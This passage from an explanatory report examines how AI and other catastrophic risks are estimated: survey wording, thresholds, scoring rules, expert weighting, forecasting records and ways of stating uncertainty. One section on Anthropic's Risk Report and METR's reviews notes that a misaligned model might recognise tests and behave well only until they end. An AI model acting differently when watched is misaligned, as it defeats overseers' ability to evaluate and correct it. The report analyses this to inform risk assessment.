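| The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of such machines | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for loss of control than for AI in general, although loss of control is the narrower event. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples this large, and the 2022 survey also found a gap in the same direction. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

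Limiting the question to 100 years had little effect on the estimates. Researchers may expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they may pay little attention to the time limit.

The low mean in the last row is harder to explain. It is little more than half the mean for the broadest extinction question, but it should be at least as high, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and the question assumed that the machines would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving some of it for the good ones may have lowered the highest answers.

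These effects are small compared with the disagreement among people given the same wording. The middle 90% of researchers' answers to the broadest extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

The effect of wording is hard to isolate unless respondents are randomly assigned to different wordings. The high answers at the Harvard book talk may be partly due to the added assumption about AI companies, but Kestin and Soares also had people choose from ranges instead of answering freely, and they asked more than two years after the researchers' survey.

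In the tournament's follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. They also changed the question to ask for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause, as Hadshar notes. A literal reader would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' answer for 2100 was 1%, the same as their tournament median for extinction from any cause, so the apparent fourfold increase in their estimate may be partly due to this omission.

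The experts' estimates also varied with the definition of advanced AI. Their median was 6% assuming that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070, but 3% assuming that AI had made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Only 23 experts answered, so the difference may not be reliable. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Studies that use the word "catastrophe" can differ by a factor of hundreds in how many deaths they require.

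| Study | Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Delphi, 2025 | Catastrophic harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
| Nuclear survey, 2024 | Nuclear catastrophe | Over 10 million deaths within five years |
| Tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors |
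| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |

Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and Covid-19, which killed well over a million people, both passed the Delphi's thresholds. Neither came close to the tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths. Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that anything in recorded history would qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is little more than 3% in any five-year period.

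Saeri and colleagues first set the Delphi's financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because estimates of current damage from some of the risks already exceeded that amount. But the "severe" category still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to no category.

The Delphi's alternative thresholds also differ in severity. The scale placed a permanent authoritarian takeover alongside a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might be closer to 100 million deaths. If one expert took "catastrophic" to mean an expensive cyberattack and another took it to mean the end of democracy, their average would combine probabilities of very different events.

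The AI Impacts question is also broader than the tournament's because it includes disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. If everybody survived under the permanent control of machines, that would count for AI Impacts but not as a catastrophe in the tournament. The AI Impacts median of 5% and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction are therefore estimates of different outcomes.

### From five years to seventy-five

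The Delphi's highest figure was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for a catastrophe by 2100. To put both on a long horizon, an analyst might assume a constant rate and apply the formula for repeated periods. Seventy-five years contain 15 periods of five years, so

1 − (1 − 0.215)^15 ≈ 97%

This number and the 12% are for different events, so they don't show that the Delphi panel was eight times as worried. The constant rate is also hard to believe. It implies between three and four such disasters in 75 years, which is conceivable for losses of $100 billion, especially since 2% yearly inflation would shrink that sum to about $23 billion in today's money by the end. But the rate would stay constant only if governments learned nothing from the first disaster.

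Assuming a constant rate can distort short-term estimates, as the tournament shows. Spreading the AI experts' 12% evenly from 2022 to 2100 would put about 1.3% before 2030. Their median for 2030 was only 0.35%, because they expected most of the risk to come later.

Averaging causes a further problem, because the 21.5% is a mean of widely differing answers. Suppose half of the experts had said 43% and the other half zero. Over 75 years, the first group's estimate would rise to almost 100% and the second group's would stay at zero, for an average of about 50%. Applying the formula to the mean gives 97% because it treats every expert as having said 21.5%.

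The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are a better comparison because they need no rescaling. The median chance of an AI catastrophe by then was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The Delphi's figure is about 60 times the experts' median and 2,000 times the superforecasters' median. Saeri and colleagues cite their more lenient definition as a reason for the difference.

The threshold could account for much of the gap between the Delphi and tournament estimates. If AI disasters became rarer with size at the same rate as historical epidemics, raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million would make them about 115 times rarer. The Delphi's 21.5% would then fall to about 0.2%, between the two tournament figures. But nobody knows whether AI disasters follow this pattern, and many of the Delphi's experts may have been thinking of financial losses or harm to democracy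 instead of deaths. The Delphi estimate was also based on the assumption of no new measures against AI risks, covered one of 24 risks, was a mean instead of a median, and was made three years after the tournament.

### What two estimates must share

Two estimates are comparable only if they share the same event, threshold, period, conditions, answer format and pooling rule. Analysts can correct some mismatches afterwards. They can apply a different pooling rule if the individual answers are published, and they can convert between periods without assuming a constant rate if there are forecasts for several dates. To convert between thresholds, they need a curve of probability against severity, like the one Barrett draws. For AI, such a curve would itself be a judgement.

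Differences in format are the hardest to correct for, because nobody knows what the same people would have answered on another scale. They also complicate comparisons between AI and asteroids. An impact rate based on asteroid counts is the same whether astronomers express it as a percentage or as "1 in X", but a survey estimate of AI risk may depend on which format respondents used.

Ratios between risks may be more stable than the estimates themselves when the same people judge all the risks. In the public experiment, the median for extinction through AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered as "1 in X", even though both medians were more than 500,000 times lower in the second format. This is only one pair of risks, and extinction through AI is part of the total, so the ratio between separate risks such as AI and asteroids might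 not be as stable.

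## What can be checked: track records and calibration

Rewording a question can show that an estimate is unstable, but testing its accuracy requires comparing it with what happened. For extinction forecasts, nobody will be left to make that comparison if humanity dies out. If humanity survives to 2100, the comparison will come too late to guide decisions now, and it will favour whoever gave the lowest number, even if humanity survived only by luck. A forecaster who always answers zero will have a perfect record, because extinction forecasts can only be scored if extinction hasn't happened.

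Researchers therefore check forecasters on substitute tasks. They ask questions with known answers, score short-range forecasts from the same field, or measure how well forecasters predict each other's answers. These checks all assume that skill at the substitute task carries over to forecasting extinction, an assumption nobody can test directly.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

Smaller catastrophes leave survivors who can keep score, but rarity causes a problem of its own. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. For a stated probability f, the Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event occurs and f² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if it occurs and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. If the true yearly risk is p, the average scores are

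Brier: p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

Logarithmic: −p ln(f) − (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

| True risk | Stated risk | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.009981 | 0.0701 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.009900 | 0.0560 |

If the true risk is 1% a year, the more accurate forecaster scores better on average under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, but the Brier advantage is only 0.000081 a year. Each year without a disaster puts the 0.1% forecaster slightly ahead, and a single disaster erases the lead from about 180 such years on the Brier score or 250 on the logarithmic score. There is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without a disaster, leaving the 0.1% forecaster ahead.

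An analyst would need about 630 years of observations to tell the 1% forecaster from the 0.1% forecaster with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever is right. The analyst would side with the 1% forecaster after three or more disasters and with the 0.1% forecaster otherwise. By the same standard, 11 questions are enough to tell a forecaster who says 5% from one who says 50%, although those estimates also differ tenfold. Observing ten unrelated hazards with the same risk would shorten the wait to 63 years, but few catastrophes are unrelated. The test also can't be used for human extinction, because no one could observe three extinctions.

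Karger and colleagues, in their proposal for existential-risk tournaments, recommend the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near zero. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, compared with a Brier penalty of 1. That is a good reason not to forecast zero, but when a forecaster repeats the same probability every year, both scores for that forecast depend only on the number of disasters and the number of years. Changing the scoring rule therefore cannot make up for a lack of disasters in the record.

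### How weighted panels have done on test questions

Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions, has the longest record of validation. Organisers usually consult experts because nobody can observe the quantities of interest, so researchers validate the model on the test questions instead. They set the weights with some of the questions and compare the weighted panel with a plain average on the rest.

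Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights on 33 expert panels from 2006 to 2015. They set the performance weights using about 80% of each panel's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A panel with ten questions, for example, has 45 possible splits into eight and two. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42.

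The weighted panels scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges, although their calibration was slightly worse. Across the 49 panels, their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. In the earlier set of 33, their information score was about double that for equal weights, which roughly means that their 90% ranges were half as wide. The comparison multiplies the two scores, so a large gain in information can outweigh a small loss in calibration. That tradeoff is less attractive for catastrophes, where the outcomes outside a narrow range may matter most.

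Earlier studies had reached conflicting results, partly because some of them held out only one question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts fit the data equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst holds out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the held-out tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. Holding out a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

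Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by luck. If the real experts also differed only by luck, the original panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 panels. It did in 20. This is strong evidence that some people judge uncertainty better than others, and that they do so consistently across questions.

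However, about three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 panels had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual cut-off for acceptable performance. Most respondents to surveys on AI risk face no such test, and it would be optimistic to assume that they would do better.

The method has also failed on topics related to global catastrophe. In one panel on ice sheets, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on held-out questions. In a 2018 ice-sheet panel with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of holding out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the total weight, so the choice of held-out questions could determine whose estimates counted.

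Most of the method's record comes from engineering, health and the natural sciences. Organisers have used it for nuclear safety, air pollution, food-borne disease, invasive fish, aviation and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. All of these fields have measurements that organisers can use to write test questions. AI is not among the applications that Cooke and colleagues highlight, and success in these other fields is weak evidence that the method would identify the best judges of AI catastrophe risk.

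The advice to combine experts' distributions instead of their percentiles also matters for ordinary surveys, which usually ask for a single best guess. In a panel on food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. When the organisers combined the experts' full distributions, the median of the result was close to 200. Across all the panels, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights.

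### The tournament's first scored questions

Short-range forecasts can test people on questions about the field itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

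Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
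| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one independent result than to four. On any single test, the experts' probability was only two to four times as high as the superforecasters'.

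Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

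Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. For the same reason, a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will look accurate until a catastrophe happens. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

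The lack of correlation between short-range accuracy and views on extinction doesn't favour people with low estimates or those with high ones. It is also less conclusive than it seems, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill imprecisely, and this noise pushes correlations towards zero even when a real link exists.

### From AI progress to AI danger

Forecasters had underestimated AI before the 2022 tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that in contests the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, scores on the MATH benchmark landed in the far upper tail of the forecasts, and superforecasters missed by the widest margins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, but it quotes Steinhardt saying only that progress beat forecasters'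 expectations. It also notes that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers expected a machine able to write a high-school history essay to be years away.

These misses may mean that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction through AI is also too low, but they bear mostly on whether very capable AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that such AI will arrive by 2050 and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total of 0.2%. If the benchmark results convince the forecaster that such AI is certain to arrive by then, the total rises to 1%. It can rise further only if the forecaster also raises the 1%, and a score on mathematics problems is little evidence about that figure.

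The superforecasters' answers fit this example. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. They doubted the later steps of Carlsmith's argument rather than the arrival of powerful AI.

Fast progress could still raise the second probability. It leaves less time for safety research and regulation, so a given level of capability may be more dangerous if it arrives in 2030 than in 2060. The forecasters may also have a general habit of expecting too little change, which would lower their estimates of catastrophe too. The climate questions are evidence against such a habit, because the same forecasters expected too much change there. The benchmark results give good reason to expect capable AI sooner and to raise estimates of near-term risk somewhat, but they do not show that the experts' 3% is right.

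Better-chosen questions could tell forecasters more. Karger and colleagues propose rating a short-range question by how much its answer would change forecasts of the catastrophe, relative to how much forecasters would still disagree:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if yes − average forecast if no| / average spread of forecasts after each answer

For example, if forecasters would on average give a catastrophe an 8% chance if the answer to a question were yes and a 2% chance if it were no, with a spread of 3 percentage points in both cases, the ratio is 2. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would have a ratio of about zero. The ratio measures only how informative forecasters believe a question is, and they could all be wrong about which signs come before a catastrophe.

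More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Other questions cover public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. The answers will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the others in their views on extinction. The oldest AI survey has offered a similar test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) pointed out that its respondents expected many milestones within a decade and that the results would test individual experts.

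### Forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts are old enough to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that historical ones are often too vague to check, or depend on data that nobody collects any more. The best exception is in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that various countries would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All these questions had answers by 2022.

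| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 cases | 9 of 40 cases |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other participants' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons, mainly because they were better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. They beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time. So expertise can help over decades, at least for some political questions, but the evidence comes from very few people. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they answered quickly.

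The questions were also much easier to score than questions about extinction. Tetlock and colleagues chose changes that were slow but not too rare, and these occurred in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases. They also found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare event can thus change which group appears to have better judgement.

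Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to round very small probabilities down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who believed in a 0.1% risk and someone who believed in a 4% risk would have given the same answer, so the study cannot show whether people can distinguish such risks.

Finer scales capture useful information on ordinary questions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that rounding superforecasters' answers to seven equal categories raised their average Brier score, where lower is better, by about 10%. But seven categories is a very coarse scale, and a superforecaster could tell 30% from 40% without being able to tell 0.1% from 1%.

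### Scoring by agreement

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by scoring teams of forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. It resembles Keynes's newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose, so those who understand the contest stop asking which face is prettiest. To keep forecasters from neglecting the question in the same way, Karger and colleagues prevent the teams from communicating. The teams then have no obvious signal to coordinate on, so each team's best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence.

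Researchers report that in short-range tests, asking people to predict each other's forecasts often gave results as accurate as asking them to predict events. They propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks what other forecasters will answer, and checking whether the reciprocal answers anticipate how forecasts later change. This could show that the method reduces noise, but no one knows how quickly its accuracy declines over decades.

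Reciprocal scoring also gives a weaker incentive to find the truth when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose a forecaster has good private evidence that a risk is 5%, while everyone else will say 0.4%. The forecaster gets the best score by predicting 0.4%, so the evidence affects the result only if the forecaster can share it and persuade the others. The method works best when people have much the same information and differ mainly through careless errors. On AI, forecasters often disagree about which arguments count as evidence.

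The Olympiad question shows how far agreement can be from accuracy. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for it in 2022, a participant who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 would have received a perfect score. One who expected them to say 50% would have scored badly, even though AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

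## Stating uncertainty without a single probability

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against outcomes, and a figure such as 0.38% does not show whether it is based on decades of observation or brief reflection. Some analysts therefore rate the evidence separately from the likelihood. Others give a range of probabilities, measure the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, or decline to rank risks by probability.

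### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses two scales to describe uncertainty. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Its confidence ratings run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. A probability of 50% can be given with very high confidence, as for a fair coin landing heads, or with very low confidence, as by someone who knows nothing about the question.

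RAND uses a simpler confidence scale of high, medium and low, and warns readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability. Low confidence means that the present understanding of a process "could easily change in the future". Analysts who have low confidence that a supereruption would cause civilization to collapse do not necessarily have high confidence that it would survive. RAND has medium confidence in its understanding of how humanity recovers from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples, and low confidence in its understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to collapse.

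The climate panel's likelihood terms are too coarse for extinction risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI and the one-in-a-million chance of a 10 km asteroid striking this century would both count as "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is nearly four thousand times the second. For such risks, a confidence rating is more useful with a number than with one of these terms.

AI companies also describe risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report supports its conclusion with four narrower claims: experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments about training methods each make it "somewhat unlikely".

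Four modest claims can add up to a strong one, but less so if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 50% and would lower it to 20% on hearing either of the "unlikely" claims alone, or to 30% on hearing either of the others. If the four claims are independent evidence, together they lower the probability to about 1%. If one hidden flaw could undermine all four, it should stay much closer to 20%. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A misaligned model that recognised a test could behave well just until the test ended.

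*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

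Both judgements matter for what the company should do next. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, that reason will weaken as they improve, and the company will need better tests before that happens. Someone who read only that the risk was low might see no reason to change anything.

A single scale can also hide why a rating has changed. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low". A reader who saw only the two ratings could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the company had become less sure.

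The reviewers' own evidence was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It covered a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader told only that the risk was "low" in both cases would not know that METR had far more evidence for the second judgment.

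### Six risks without a ranking

In 2022, the US Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. The table summarizes its findings on likelihood and evidence.

| Risk | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions and many other factors | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
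| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Robust near-term temperature predictions, less certain in later decades |
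| Pandemics | No figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong for a rise in natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions, limited for timing and global effects |

The likelihoods in this column measure different things. The asteroid figure is a rate of impacts, the climate figures are probabilities of reaching a temperature, and the nuclear figures show how much other people's estimates differ. They therefore can't be used to rank the six risks, and RAND did not try to rank them.

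It gives two main reasons. First, there is little evidence about the probabilities of many of the risks. Structured elicitation can sometimes fill such gaps, but it "would likely fall short" for very new or poorly understood risks. Second, the risks arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more information than it revealed.

RAND seems to disagree with Beard and colleagues about expert elicitation. Beard and colleagues thought AI was one of the risks most in need of a Delphi study, but they and RAND may want different things from elicitation. The 2025 Delphi study of AI risks gave a useful picture of what experts believe and why, even though nobody can show that its percentages are accurate. RAND is right to distrust the percentages, but the experts' explanations are still worth collecting.

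For each risk, RAND asks how the disaster could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. It does not rank the risks. It considers damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities as well as deaths, because a disaster that destroyed governments could be a catastrophe even if relatively few people died.

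Describing how a catastrophe could unfold can guide action even without a probability. RAND gives the example of a severe solar storm that threatens electricity grids. Engineers could shield equipment or install controls that switch it off when a warning arrives. Utilities could stockpile large transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could store food in case the power stayed off. These measures could help whether such storms come every century or every millennium, although the frequency would still affect how much to spend on them.

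Aleatory uncertainty normally comes from chance and epistemic uncertainty from ignorance, but RAND uses the terms differently. It calls uncertainty aleatory when it concerns things that researchers know or could find out, such as the chance of a large asteroid impact, and epistemic when it concerns things that are "both unknown and not knowable", such as the chance of nuclear war. Yet the uncertainty about asteroid 2024 YR4 was almost entirely epistemic in the usual sense.

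Lohn and RAND use "epistemic" differently, which could mislead someone who reads both reports. When Lohn calls AI risk mostly epistemic, he means that more evidence would help, whereas RAND's sense of the word suggests that the answer cannot be known. RAND is not entirely consistent, since it adds that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which would be impossible if the facts were unknowable.

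Even without a ranking, the government has to choose between the risks. If it spends ten times as much on pandemics as on asteroids, it has in effect judged that the money does more good there. RAND also makes some comparisons. It expects the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade and the other four to rise, although it cannot tell how much the risk from AI will rise. It also plots the risks on a chart by quality of evidence and geographic extent, and bases its advice on where they fall.

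RAND's approach may leave people underprepared for a poorly understood risk. RAND recommends developing plans when adequate evidence supports an assessment, and funding research to reduce the uncertainty. Its list of possible measures marks response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. But for nuclear war, it recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies and planning how to keep government running, which could also help after many kinds of AI disaster.

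The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), is another official assessment that does not endorse a particular policy. The panel that gave technical feedback on it, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, does not endorse one either. Governments therefore have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

### Ranges of probability

An analyst who can't defend a single probability can instead give the lowest and highest values that seem defensible, without saying which values in between are more likely. The nuclear range of "negligible to greater than 80%" is different because it spans estimates from many sources, and the people behind each estimate may have felt quite sure of it.

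Ranges of probability can explain the choices Ellsberg observed, which no single probability fits. Someone facing the urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls might give the chance of drawing red as a range from 0 to 100%, and the same for black. If they judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning, they will prefer the urn with 50 balls of each colour, whichever colour wins the prize.

Whether a wide range matters depends on the decision. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safety measure costs 15 units and cuts the probability p of catastrophe by 60%. The expected saving is

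0.6 × p × 1,000 = 600p

so the measure is worth buying if p is above 2.5%. An analyst with a range of 3% to 12% should recommend it without needing to narrow the range. One with a range of 0.1% to 1% should advise against it. If the range runs from 0.1% to 25%, like the estimates of the skeptic and concerned groups, it contains values on both sides of the threshold and cannot settle the question. But if the measure cost only half a unit, even the skeptics should support it.

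Multiplying probabilities along a chain of events quickly widens the range of an estimate. An analyst might put the chance of an event at 10% to 50%, the chance that it is severe enough at 5% to 50%, and the chance that society then fails at 10% to 100%. Multiplying the low values gives 0.05%, and multiplying the high values gives 25%, which is 500 times as large.

New evidence doesn't always narrow a range of probabilities. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as it is if it won't. The result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, so a range of 0.1% to 25% becomes 1% to 77%. The ratio of the highest value to the lowest falls from 250 to 78, but the gap in percentage points triples. A range of 0 to 100% best expresses complete ignorance, but an analyst who starts with it can't learn anything from such evidence, because 0% stays at 0% and 100% stays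 at 100%. The analyst first has to use judgement to rule out the extremes.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes a different way to show ignorance, borrowed from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. An expert divides 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Belief is the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is 100% minus the weight of evidence against it. The evidential reasoning that Tonn and Stiefel considered has the same structure. If their approach gave 10% support to extinction and 30% to survival, extinction would have a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 70%.

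The two numbers can differ, as the example of a court witness shows. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury's Belief in that person's guilt is 80%. The remaining 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person.

Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability by ignoring the uncommitted part and calculating C/(C + N). The table applies this formula to his die with three hidden sides and to possible positions for the two groups that disagree about AI.

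| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The second and third rows show that the two groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, even though one gives it a probability of 0.1% and the other 25%. They would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. But the last row also gives 25%, so nobody can tell from the probability alone which position the concerned group holds.

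Lohn does not think the two groups have the same Belief. The concerned participants cited cases where a more intelligent species drove a less intelligent one to extinction, and the skeptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow. He infers from this that the concerned group would have a high value for C and the skeptics a high value for N. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which suggests that the groups handle ignorance differently, though the survey had no question about this.

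The example's result also depends heavily on how one converts the numbers into a probability. Lohn's formula in effect divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence. Splitting it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give the skeptics in the table a probability of 25% instead of 0.1%, and the concerned group in the third row 50%. The same choice arose with the hidden sides of the die. Evidence theory lets experts state their ignorance openly, but anyone who needs a single probability must still choose how to divide that ignorance.

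Analysts can also add ignorance themselves. If an expert says there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of none, and the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable, the three numbers become 0.06 for catastrophe, 0.24 for none and 0.7 for ignorance. The probability is still 20%, but Belief falls to 6% and Plausibility rises to 76%, solely because of the analyst's opinion of the expert.

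### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts give a catastrophe 15% and 20%, and both mean the remainder as evidence against it. Lohn multiplies their numbers to see where they agree:

Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

Both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so they add up to one again, which makes Belief and Plausibility both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

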